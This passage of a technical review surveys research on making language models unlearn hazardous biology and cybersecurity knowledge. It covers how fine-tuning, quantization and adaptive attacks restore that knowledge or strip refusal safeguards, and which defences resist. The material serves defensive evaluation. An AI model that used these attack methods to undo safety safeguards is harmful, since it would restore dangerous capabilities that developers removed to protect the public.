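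The researchers then tried three ways of making every model forget biology. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) trains normally on other topics but raises the loss on biology text, especially on words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the other topics while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, and uses no biology text. RMU scrambles activations on the biology text.

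They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which is an increase of about half in perplexity. The table shows how much less unintended damage unlearning did in the most disentangled models than in the one trained normally. The unlearning used no data from the neighbouring topics, which include medicine and chemistry.

| Method | Cost to other topics | Cost to neighbouring topics |
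|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The WGA results are the strongest evidence because they split into the same two groups as the entanglement measures. The RMU results fit this grouping less clearly, since the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most disentangled ones. RMU's side effects were also so small initially, about a hundredth of WDR's, that a fourfold reduction makes little practical difference.

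Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, since a different training procedure may alter other properties of a model. Masking steers biology into one attention head and 64 feed-forward units per layer, so the disentangled models probably also stored biology in fewer places. The unlearning methods were not given those locations, but concentrated knowledge might still be easier for gradient-based methods to change. The experiment therefore shows that models trained this way lose less when they forget biology. Entanglement is a likely reason, but the experiment does not fully separate its effect from that of storing biology in fewer places.

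The models also had to forget all of biology. A developer worried about biological weapons would want to remove only a small part of it, and that part shares far more with the rest of biology than biology shares with geography or history.

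## How much fine-tuning brings back

Standard unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. In one set of experiments, researchers made a model unlearn certain facts and then retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the others returned to at least 88% of the original level. Training on a few examples or on unrelated data can also bring knowledge back, and so can rounding the weights. Developers have tried to make models resist fine-tuning, but much of the resistance disappeared when other researchers changed the settings.

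### Telling hidden facts from newly taught ones

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget set can show how quickly its score recovers, but not whether the model remembered the answers or learned them from the fine-tuning. Even a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity to store the WMDP answer key hundreds of times over. Counting the training steps doesn't resolve this, because no particular number of steps separates remembering from learning.

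Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by testing models on facts that the fine-tuning data left out:

1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, and split them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Make the model unlearn both groups.
3. Retrain it on T only.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

If the model answers the questions in V after retraining on T, the answers must still have been in its weights. Retraining on T can recover them because unlearning suppressed both groups in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other. The conclusion that the answers were already there holds for an update of any size, since even full fine-tuning cannot teach the model answers that are absent from the training data.

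To check this reasoning, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and trained a model on one group of them. Its accuracy on the birthdays of the other group, which it had never seen, was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

They also define removal strictly. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should match those of a model that originally learned 1949, apart from random variation in training. High accuracy on V shows that a method fails this standard, but low accuracy does not prove that it succeeds, because a better attack might still find the answers.

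The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: Gradient Difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

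The original model is retrained too, so that gains from practice with the question format are not counted as recovered knowledge. For facts learned in pretraining, every recovery rate was above 88%.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how many of the facts survived, because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right. Suppose the original model scores 60%. Perfect removal would leave a score of 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 52.8%, which preserves about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing and is still much closer to complete survival than to removal.

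Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the dates until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

Facts learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. For the invented birthdays, recovery rates were below 35% with Gradient Difference and with training on incorrect answers, but still high with RMU. Testing a method on invented facts taught through fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well it would work on knowledge from pretraining.

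The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might leave V suppressed. To see how serious this was, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them using only the second half, so the facts stayed in the first half. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on similar ones the model was meant to keep, so the suppression was quite selective. Retraining still raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%. The test also needs unrelated facts, which is a harder limitation because a skill such as programming does not divide into them.

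Xiao and colleagues used the same design to test a newer method, MLP Breaking, which trains feed-forward layers to produce outputs perpendicular to their original ones. MLP Breaking lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 27.3%, but retraining raised it to 55.8%, recovering 94% of the loss. On biology questions, RMU lowered the score from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining recovered 62% of the loss.

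### Few examples, unrelated data and rounding

Recovery often takes very little data. In experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back supposedly removed capabilities, according to *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026). *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can quickly restore unlearned information.

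Fine-tuning on unrelated data also gives clearer evidence that knowledge was hidden rather than removed than fine-tuning on the forget set does, because unrelated data cannot supply the missing answers. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) tested this with image classifiers that had to forget particular training examples. After unlearning, accuracy on those examples was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retain set raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left accuracy at 50% in a classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten examples, so the retain set had not taught the answers. The effect appeared across a wide variety of unlearning methods, but language models store much more than image labels, and training one from scratch for comparison takes far more compute.

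Quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge without any training. It stores each weight with fewer possible values so that a model takes up less memory, and many people use it simply to run models on cheaper hardware. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. Both values become 0.5, which erases the edit. Unlearning methods that protect other abilities tend to make small changes, so quantization is especially likely to undo them. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models unlearned with such methods kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits.

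### Training against a simulated attacker

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, developers can try including fine-tuning in the unlearning process. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR. It starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. At each step, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker might, measures how well the safeguard has held, and adjusts the model from before the attack. The objective is to minimise

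λ_TR · mean of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, the mean is over simulated attacks, and L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the knowledge. Tracing the effect of each weight through a whole fine-tuning run may not be feasible. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it fell again. Rewarding high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better, and the simulated attacker failed throughout its run.

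The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. WMDP scores after fine-tuning are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, most of which the model had not faced in training.

| WMDP subject | Undefended | RMU, before → after fine-tuning | TAR, before → after fine-tuning | Rest of MMLU, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
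| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept the scores much closer to guessing than RMU did, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by about 11 points. The average score can also be low even when some attacks succeed. If 21 attacks left the biology score at 28% and five raised it to 65%, the average would be about 35%, and an attacker would keep the model from one of the five. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates.

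### What happened when other researchers repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR using its published biology model and original code. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP score to about 45%. In the new tests, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but a single run is poor evidence of resistance. An attack that works one time in three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

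Attacks also generally gave more consistent results when run with a widely used training library than with the original custom code. LoRA largely defeated TAR, while full fine-tuning with otherwise the same settings was less successful, as Tamirisa and colleagues had already found. A defence that holds against full fine-tuning may therefore fail against low-rank updates, even though full fine-tuning can represent every change that LoRA can.

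Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason why TAR worked at all. In the attacks that failed, the first few training steps produced very large gradients, and the model's loss rose sharply. They suspected that these steps damaged the model too badly for it to recover. When they started training more gently, the spike largely disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. TAR seems to have worked by making fine-tuning unstable, so it stops working once an attacker stabilises the training.

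TAR had not removed the knowledge either. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone restored most of the biology score. An earlier version of the model scored near chance in the standard test format, but above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies. The later version fixed this weakness but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

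The researchers found similar problems with RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its designers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When the researchers repeated the attack with shuffled data, the defended model sometimes became almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of the defended model's ability to answer harmful questions. In an earlier test by Deeb and Roger, training restored as much accuracy in a RepNoise model as it did in the original model.

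### Making the unlearned model harder to leave

Another approach is to look for weights from which a small change does not bring the knowledge back. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to do well even after the worst small change to its weights. Applied to unlearning, it minimises

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + ε) + α · L_retain(θ)

where ε is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Suppose two models both score 25% on forgotten questions, but moving a certain weight by 0.1 raises one model's score to 60% and the other's to 27%. Ordinary unlearning treats the two as equally good, while SAM prefers the second.

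*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, and also helped against jailbreak prompts. But SAM's objective covers only weight changes up to size ρ, and a longer fine-tuning run can move the weights further. Xiao and colleagues add that SAM still works mainly through the dominant directions of the activations, which retraining easily restores.

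Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked at the path back to the original model. They found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning, as did linear mode connectivity, which describes whether models on the straight line between two sets of weights also perform well. If they do, the unlearned model is in the same broad valley of the loss as the original, and fine-tuning can move it back without first making it worse. They used these findings to design methods that regularise the weights, and report that these resist relearning better than earlier methods.

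It is easy to move a model's weights a large distance without removing any capability. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by a, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the rest by b. Doubling a and halving b changes both weights but leaves the output the same. Checking connectivity reveals this. Halfway along the line between the old and new weights, the values are 1.5a and 0.75b, which give 1.125 times the original output, so the model barely changes along the way.

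Moving the weights far from their original values can also damage other abilities. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiments on forgetting biology, a method that pushed the weights away did about a hundred times as much damage to other topics as RMU. Wybitul and colleagues used different models and tests from Siddiqui and colleagues, but the damage is a reason to doubt that distance will be enough for language models.

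### Why freezing the critical weights is not enough

Wei and colleagues tried to defend the low-rank safeguard in Llama-2-7B-chat by finding the weights it depends on and preventing fine-tuning from changing them. This barely helped against fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The table also gives their results for fewer examples, as the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse.

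| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped substantially with ten examples but made little difference with 50, even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. That fits the results, but they did not trace any such route. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning weakens the signal that reaches the frozen weights along the old route. Suppose a frozen weight multiplies a harm signal by 3, and the model refuses when the result exceeds 2. A signal of 1 gives 3, so the model refuses. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the signal falls to 0.5, the result is 1.5 and the model complies, even though the frozen weight has not changed.

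Under either explanation, protecting a mechanism requires protecting everything that feeds into it or could replace it. In a seven-billion-weight model, freezing 67% still leaves more than two billion weights to train, and TinyLoRA changed a model's mathematical performance by training only 13 numbers. Also, only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can enforce freezing, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can unfreeze them.

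### A wider test of tamper resistance

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering, including harmful and harmless fine-tuning. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a broken model can comply with requests without giving useful help. Without the limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

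The benchmark scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether replies comply and how specific and convincing they are. Every model, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The benchmark tests refusal rather than the removal of knowledge, so these results do not show how much knowledge a good unlearning method would leave behind.

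Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. They tuned two defences against it, then searched again for the best attack settings. Booster, a defence that limits the effect of harmful training steps, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. All of these models scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack, so how effective a defence appears depends heavily on how much fine-tuning the tester allows.

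### Robust against what budget

Let B be the set of attacks that a tester allows. A model's resistance is then its score after the most successful attack in B:

score(B) = max over attacks in B of the score after the attack

Adding attacks to B can raise this maximum but never lower it, so "robust" means little without a stated budget. The budget includes the number of training steps, how many examples the attacker has and how closely they relate to the removed knowledge, which weights can change and at what rank, how many settings and random seeds the tester tries, and how much general ability the attacker is willing to lose. For example, Sepahvand and colleagues tested their own defence by fine-tuning on ten forget-set examples or 1,000 retain-set examples, in models with up to two billion weights. Success in those tests is weak evidence that the defence would withstand an attacker with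 10,000 forget-set examples.

The attacks used to test a defence also need to differ from one another. Qi and colleagues point out that a later version of the TAR paper counted 28 adversaries in its biology tests, but 20 of them used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result under independent testing was several hundred.

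Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a claim about a language model could specify that its WMDP score stays below 30% after any of 200 fine-tuning runs, each with up to 1,000 steps, up to 5,000 examples, and adapters of any rank. Someone else could then check the claim, and a developer could judge whether likely attackers have more resources than the claim covers.

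No removal method can withstand unlimited fine-tuning, because an attacker with enough data can teach the model the knowledge from scratch. A more useful standard is whether restoring the knowledge takes as much data and training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Siddiqui and colleagues could make that comparison by retraining a small classifier. For language models, a model pretrained on filtered data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), can serve as a similar reference point.

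## Why removed knowledge returns, and edits that avoid the shared directions

Unlearned knowledge seems to return so easily because standard methods mostly change directions that the model also uses for many other texts. Fine-tuning on related text repairs those directions, which brings back the suppressed answers. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid changing the shared directions. In tests on fairly small models, much less of the hazardous knowledge returned, and the models kept almost all of their general ability. The methods have been much less effective at removing tendencies, and most of the attacks used to test them come from their own designers.

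### Unlearning one fact disturbs its neighbours

There are many ways to make a model less likely to write "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It could lose the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of naming a place after "is". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight update that would unlearn this sentence in a small Llama model and compared it with the updates for other sentences. This update depended more on the wording than on the fact. Its cosine similarity was 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but 0.54 with the update for the original fact in German and only 0.04 with the one in Portuguese.

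An edit like this weakens knowledge about Madrid as well as Paris. Fine-tuning on facts about Madrid can then restore much of the lost knowledge about Paris, which would explain why training on some facts brings back others.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect one direction at a time. They found the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward activations on the forget set, then compared activations before unlearning (h₀), after unlearning (h_u) and after relearning (h_r). Along each component v, the share of the change that relearning reversed is

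recovery = (h_u − h_r)·v / (h_u − h₀)·v

Unlearning changed the dominant components most. Relearning often reversed over 90% of that change, but it reversed much less of the change along the minor components. This held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking (which alters feed-forward outputs), and for LoRA adapters of rank 8 to 64.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined the weights instead. It took the 400 leading components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on hazardous biology text and measured how much of each weight update fell along the top 50. An even spread would put 12.5% there. An attacker's fine-tuning on hazardous text put 34% there, and standard unlearning methods put 33% to 41%. Unlearning and relearning therefore favour the same directions, but about two thirds of the attacker's update lay along the other 350.

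### How fast each direction recovers

A simple case shows why fine-tuning repairs high-variance directions first. Suppose a layer multiplies the component a of its input along some direction by a weight, and unlearning has moved that weight away from its original value by a gap e. On each training example, the output is wrong by e·a. If a averages zero and has variance σ², the average squared error is e²σ², and its slope with respect to e is 2σ²e. Each step of gradient descent therefore closes a fixed fraction of the gap, and that fraction is proportional to σ². If it is cσ², the share of the gap left after T small steps is

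(1 − cσ²)^T ≈ exp(−cσ²T)

and the share recovered is

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Xiao and colleagues derive this formula for the activations of a whole model. With cT = 1, a direction with variance 4 recovers 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98%, of the distance back to its original value, while a direction with variance 0.04 recovers only 1 − e^(−0.04), or 4%.

The derivation makes two main assumptions. First, it treats training as linear, so that activations respond in proportion to changes in the weights and equally in every direction. This is reasonable only while the changes are small. Second, it assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. If the attacker found text that varied strongly along a minor direction, the formula would predict fast recovery there.

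The formula also predicts that recovery is slow but possible. Training 100 times as long would bring the direction with variance 0.04 to 98% as well. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that long training might still fail, because minor components hold details that differ from one fact to the next. Training on other facts would push these components in inconsistent directions, and the pushes would cancel out. This cancellation would protect a fact only from an attacker whose data does not contain it.

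### Filtering the weight updates

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, removes shared directions from each weight update before applying it. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is gaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and g records how the loss changes with each entry of its output. CIR filters both vectors:

ΔW = −η(P_g g)(P_a a)ᵀ

Here η is the step size. P_a projects out the average activation and the top 24 principal components, and P_g does the same for the gradients, with 36 components. Sondej and Yang compute these components on the forget set and update them after each pass through it.

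For example, suppose the first axis is the shared direction and a = (3, 1). An ordinary update responds to the input (5, 0) with strength 3 × 5 = 15, even though that input lies entirely along the shared direction. The filtered update uses (0, 1) instead, so its response to (5, 0) is zero.

Filtering individual weights works less well, because the unwanted changes run along whole rows and columns of the matrix. In the capital-cities example, Sondej and Yang used a fact about Italy to decide what to filter. The unwanted effect on the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the wanted effect on a paraphrase of the French one when they filtered individual weights, and 5% as large when they filtered whole rows and columns.

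Sondej and Yang also found that damage to other abilities predicted how much knowledge would return. In 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning usually reversed only what the model had unlearned after its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. What it had unlearned before then generally survived. This may explain why so little of the removal lasted in the experiments by Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5% loss. But Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error to fit these runs, and it may be different for other models or data.

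*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports that CIR reduced post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on WMDP biology questions and 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions, although the baselines were allowed 30 times as much damage to general text prediction. An earlier version of the abstract gives these ratios as 30 and 6. Such ratios are unstable when the baseline barely lowers accuracy, so the accuracies themselves are more informative. If CIR lowers accuracy by 32 points, the ratio is 80 when the baseline lowers it by 0.4 points and 32 when the baseline lowers it by one point.

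### Changing what the loss can see

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), puts the projection inside the loss. With RMU, the forget term becomes

L = mean of ‖P h(x_forget) − c·u‖²

where P removes the average activation and the top few principal components. Changing the dominant part of an activation no longer lowers the loss, so training has to change the minor part. MCU can be combined with CIR, since one alters the loss and the other filters the resulting updates.

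Xiao and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's test, leaving a fifth of the facts out of the relearning. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. The MMLU column comes from the cybersecurity runs.

| Method | MMLU (65.1% before) | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 49.8% |
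| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 26.4% |

Relearning reversed about 90% of the drop in the cyber score after RMU, compared with 18% after MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU were used together. With the combined methods, the MMLU score hardly changed.

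Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered the relearned cybersecurity score by 18.6 points, and then adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6. MCU without CIR helped much less. When combined with CIR, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) did better than MCU on cybersecurity but worse on biology. The cybersecurity result for SAM with CIR is the best in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, although they say that SAM offers only limited gains.

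Their strongest evidence for the explanation is a control experiment in which they kept CIR and MLP Breaking but removed other subspaces of the same dimension from the loss.

| Directions removed from the loss | Cyber, relearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Dominant (MCU) | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| The next group of components | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |

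Removing random or middling directions made almost no difference, so the benefit depends on avoiding the dominant ones. Xiao and colleagues also compared models that had unlearned to the same cyber score of about 24%. After relearning, the score was 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it, so the benefit did not come from forgetting more at the start. Unlearning to 24% took 208 training steps with MCU and 96 without it, which fits the idea that minor directions are slow to change during both unlearning and relearning.

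Some of the other results are less orderly. On biology, removing the average and one component from the loss gave a relearned score of 36.7%, worse than removing nothing, while removing the average and three components gave 24.3%. The theory doesn't predict such a jump, but small test sets could produce it. Each test set is one fifth of the questions, about 29 for biology and 41 for cyber. If the probability that a model gives to the right answer has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the standard error with 29 questions is 0.3/√29, or 5.6 points. Most of the differences between MCU and CIR alone are about that size. Chance is a less likely explanation because MCU also helped on other models, lowering the relearned cyber score from 30.3% to 24.3% on Gemma-2-9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% on Qwen3-8B.

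### Bringing a behaviour out before removing it

RepSelect, which two of its three designers developed after CIR, adds a step for behaviours that a model rarely shows. If the model isn't producing the behaviour, its activations may contain little of what the edit needs to target. RepSelect works as follows:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model shows the behaviour.
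2. With the adapter active, add up the weight gradients over the forget set for each feed-forward matrix.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of this total and damp its 512 leading directions, on both the input side and the output side.
4. Discard the adapter and change the original weights in a single step, scaled to fit a limit on damage.

Damping divides the component along each direction by the ratio of its singular value to the smallest of the 512 singular values. Suppose three directions have singular values 8, 4 and 2. The ratios are 4, 2 and 1, so damping the input side leaves 2, 2 and 2. Damping the output side as well leaves 0.5, 1 and 2, so the direction that would have contributed most to the update now contributes least.

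Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion weights but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. They tried to remove WMDP biology and cybersecurity facts, facts about famous people, sycophancy, and answers that encourage animal abuse. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text reached a KL divergence of 0.01 from the original model's. They then fine-tuned each model on similar material and measured the average probability per token that it gave to held-out answers. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced this probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines, with a median of 10 times.

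The results for biology facts in Llama-3.1-8B show what lies behind such a ratio. NPO was the best baseline there.

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Rounding the weights to four bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

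After an attack that fine-tuned the models on hazardous facts, RepSelect's reduction was 13 points and NPO's was 2. But NPO had forgotten very little before the attack, because the limit on damage stopped it early. The comparison therefore mainly shows that NPO cannot forget much without disrupting the model, and is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker can reverse its unlearning. The limit does not fully explain RepSelect's advantage. When Sondej and colleagues loosened it thirtyfold, every baseline stayed above 11% after the attack, while RepSelect reached 0.5%. However, RepSelect's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%, compared with a fall of 0.2 points at the standard limit.

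The baselines did not include CIR or MCU, so it is unclear which of the three methods is best. The adapter made little difference on WMDP, where the model's knowledge is easy to elicit, but leaving it out lost 14% to 66% of the gain on the other three datasets.

Sondej and colleagues describe the minor directions as specific to the forget set, but their measurements suggest that the method works because ordinary text hardly uses any one of these directions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten most dominant directions held 4.5% of the variance on ordinary biology text, while directions 300 to 400 held only 3.6% between them, so an edit of a given size does far less damage in the minor directions. Some minor directions do respond to very narrow topics, such as one laboratory strain of rotavirus. But the dominant directions are more specific as measured by share of variance, which was 4.3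 times as large on hazardous biology text as on ordinary biology text for the top ten, and only 1.4 times as large for directions 300 to 400.

A later variant of RepSelect is consistent with this interpretation. It takes the leading directions from the retain set and divides by the squares of their singular values, which approximate how much the retain data varies along each direction. Sondej and colleagues found that it works better than the version they used in their main tests and now recommend it.

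### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knew how RepSelect works might concentrate on the minor directions too. Sondej and colleagues simulated one who estimates the dominant directions from the fine-tuning data and damps them in every update. This attack recovered less knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning in all four cases they report. For biology facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the answer probability was 2.3% after the adaptive attack and 3.3% after the ordinary one. They also tried training only in the minor directions, with steps up to ten times as large. The answer probability reached 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests, and the largest steps destroyed the model.

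Xiao and colleagues' adaptive attack trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. It raised a model unlearned by gradient ascent to 58.6% on cybersecurity, slightly above the original score, but raised the model with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU only to 28.7%. Xiao and colleagues call the attack strictly stronger than ordinary fine-tuning, but it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did on the second model. The attack is a useful stress test, although anyone who can run it already has the original model and does not need to attack the unlearned one.

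If an adaptive attack does worse than a simple one, that is weak evidence about what a better adaptive attack could do. TAR withstood most of its designers' attacks but failed when other researchers made the first training steps gentler. Attacks on the minor directions might still fail, though, because if those directions hold details of individual facts, the facts the attacker trains on contain no information about the missing ones, and changing the optimiser can't supply it.

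An attacker can also train for longer. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), which proposes a different defence, recovery with the baseline methods kept rising towards its ceiling as the relearning budget grew a hundredfold. The attacks on CIR and MCU lasted 100 passes through the data. The attacks on RepSelect lasted only ten, but Sondej and colleagues set the learning rate so that recovery levelled off within that time, so continuing those attacks might add little. A different optimiser or a larger and more varied set of related facts could still recover more.

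Minor directions can be trained when the data is good enough. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restricted fine-tuning to directions that hardly affect a model's output on general web text, using the same kind of two-sided projection as CIR. The models still learned mathematics from 100,000 examples and programming from 104,000, and performed competitively with models trained by other fine-tuning methods. These directions differ from the minor components of a forget set, and the experiment taught skills directly instead of recovering facts from related ones. But an attacker with textbooks on the removed subject would also have direct training data, and could use such a projection to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

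### Checks by other researchers

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR independently and partly confirmed the original findings. CIR greatly reduced recovery on both WMDP subjects when combined with MLP Breaking, but helped only a little on cybersecurity when combined with RMU. The choice of loss therefore matters as much as the filter. Their test reused Sondej and Yang's questions and attack, so it would share any flaws in them.

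Some questions may be easy to guess. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cyber questions after an attack on a CIR model. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, but in only one of the other seven. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be better guessing, which would make CIR look worse than it is, but seven questions are too few to be sure.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, reached a similar explanation by studying individual weights instead of principal components. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is close to zero on all of the attacker's text, fine-tuning barely moves the weight, and an edit to it survives. They scored 30 unlearned models by how concentrated the edits were on weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. The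 score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that relearning restored. The correlation was only −0.36 for the distance between the original and unlearned weights, which Siddiqui and colleagues had found to predict resistance.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when the attacker has some of the forget set, since that text activates the edited weights. The 30 models had also learned the relevant facts through fine-tuning, which makes them easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. For a more realistic test, they deleted weights from Qwen2.5-14B that mattered mostly to hazardous cyber text. Choosing the right weights made the removal last, though it was incomplete. The model's WMDP cyber score fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and was 41.7% after fine-tuning on the retain set, while an RMU model's score rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. The deletion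 also did a lot of damage, lowering the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

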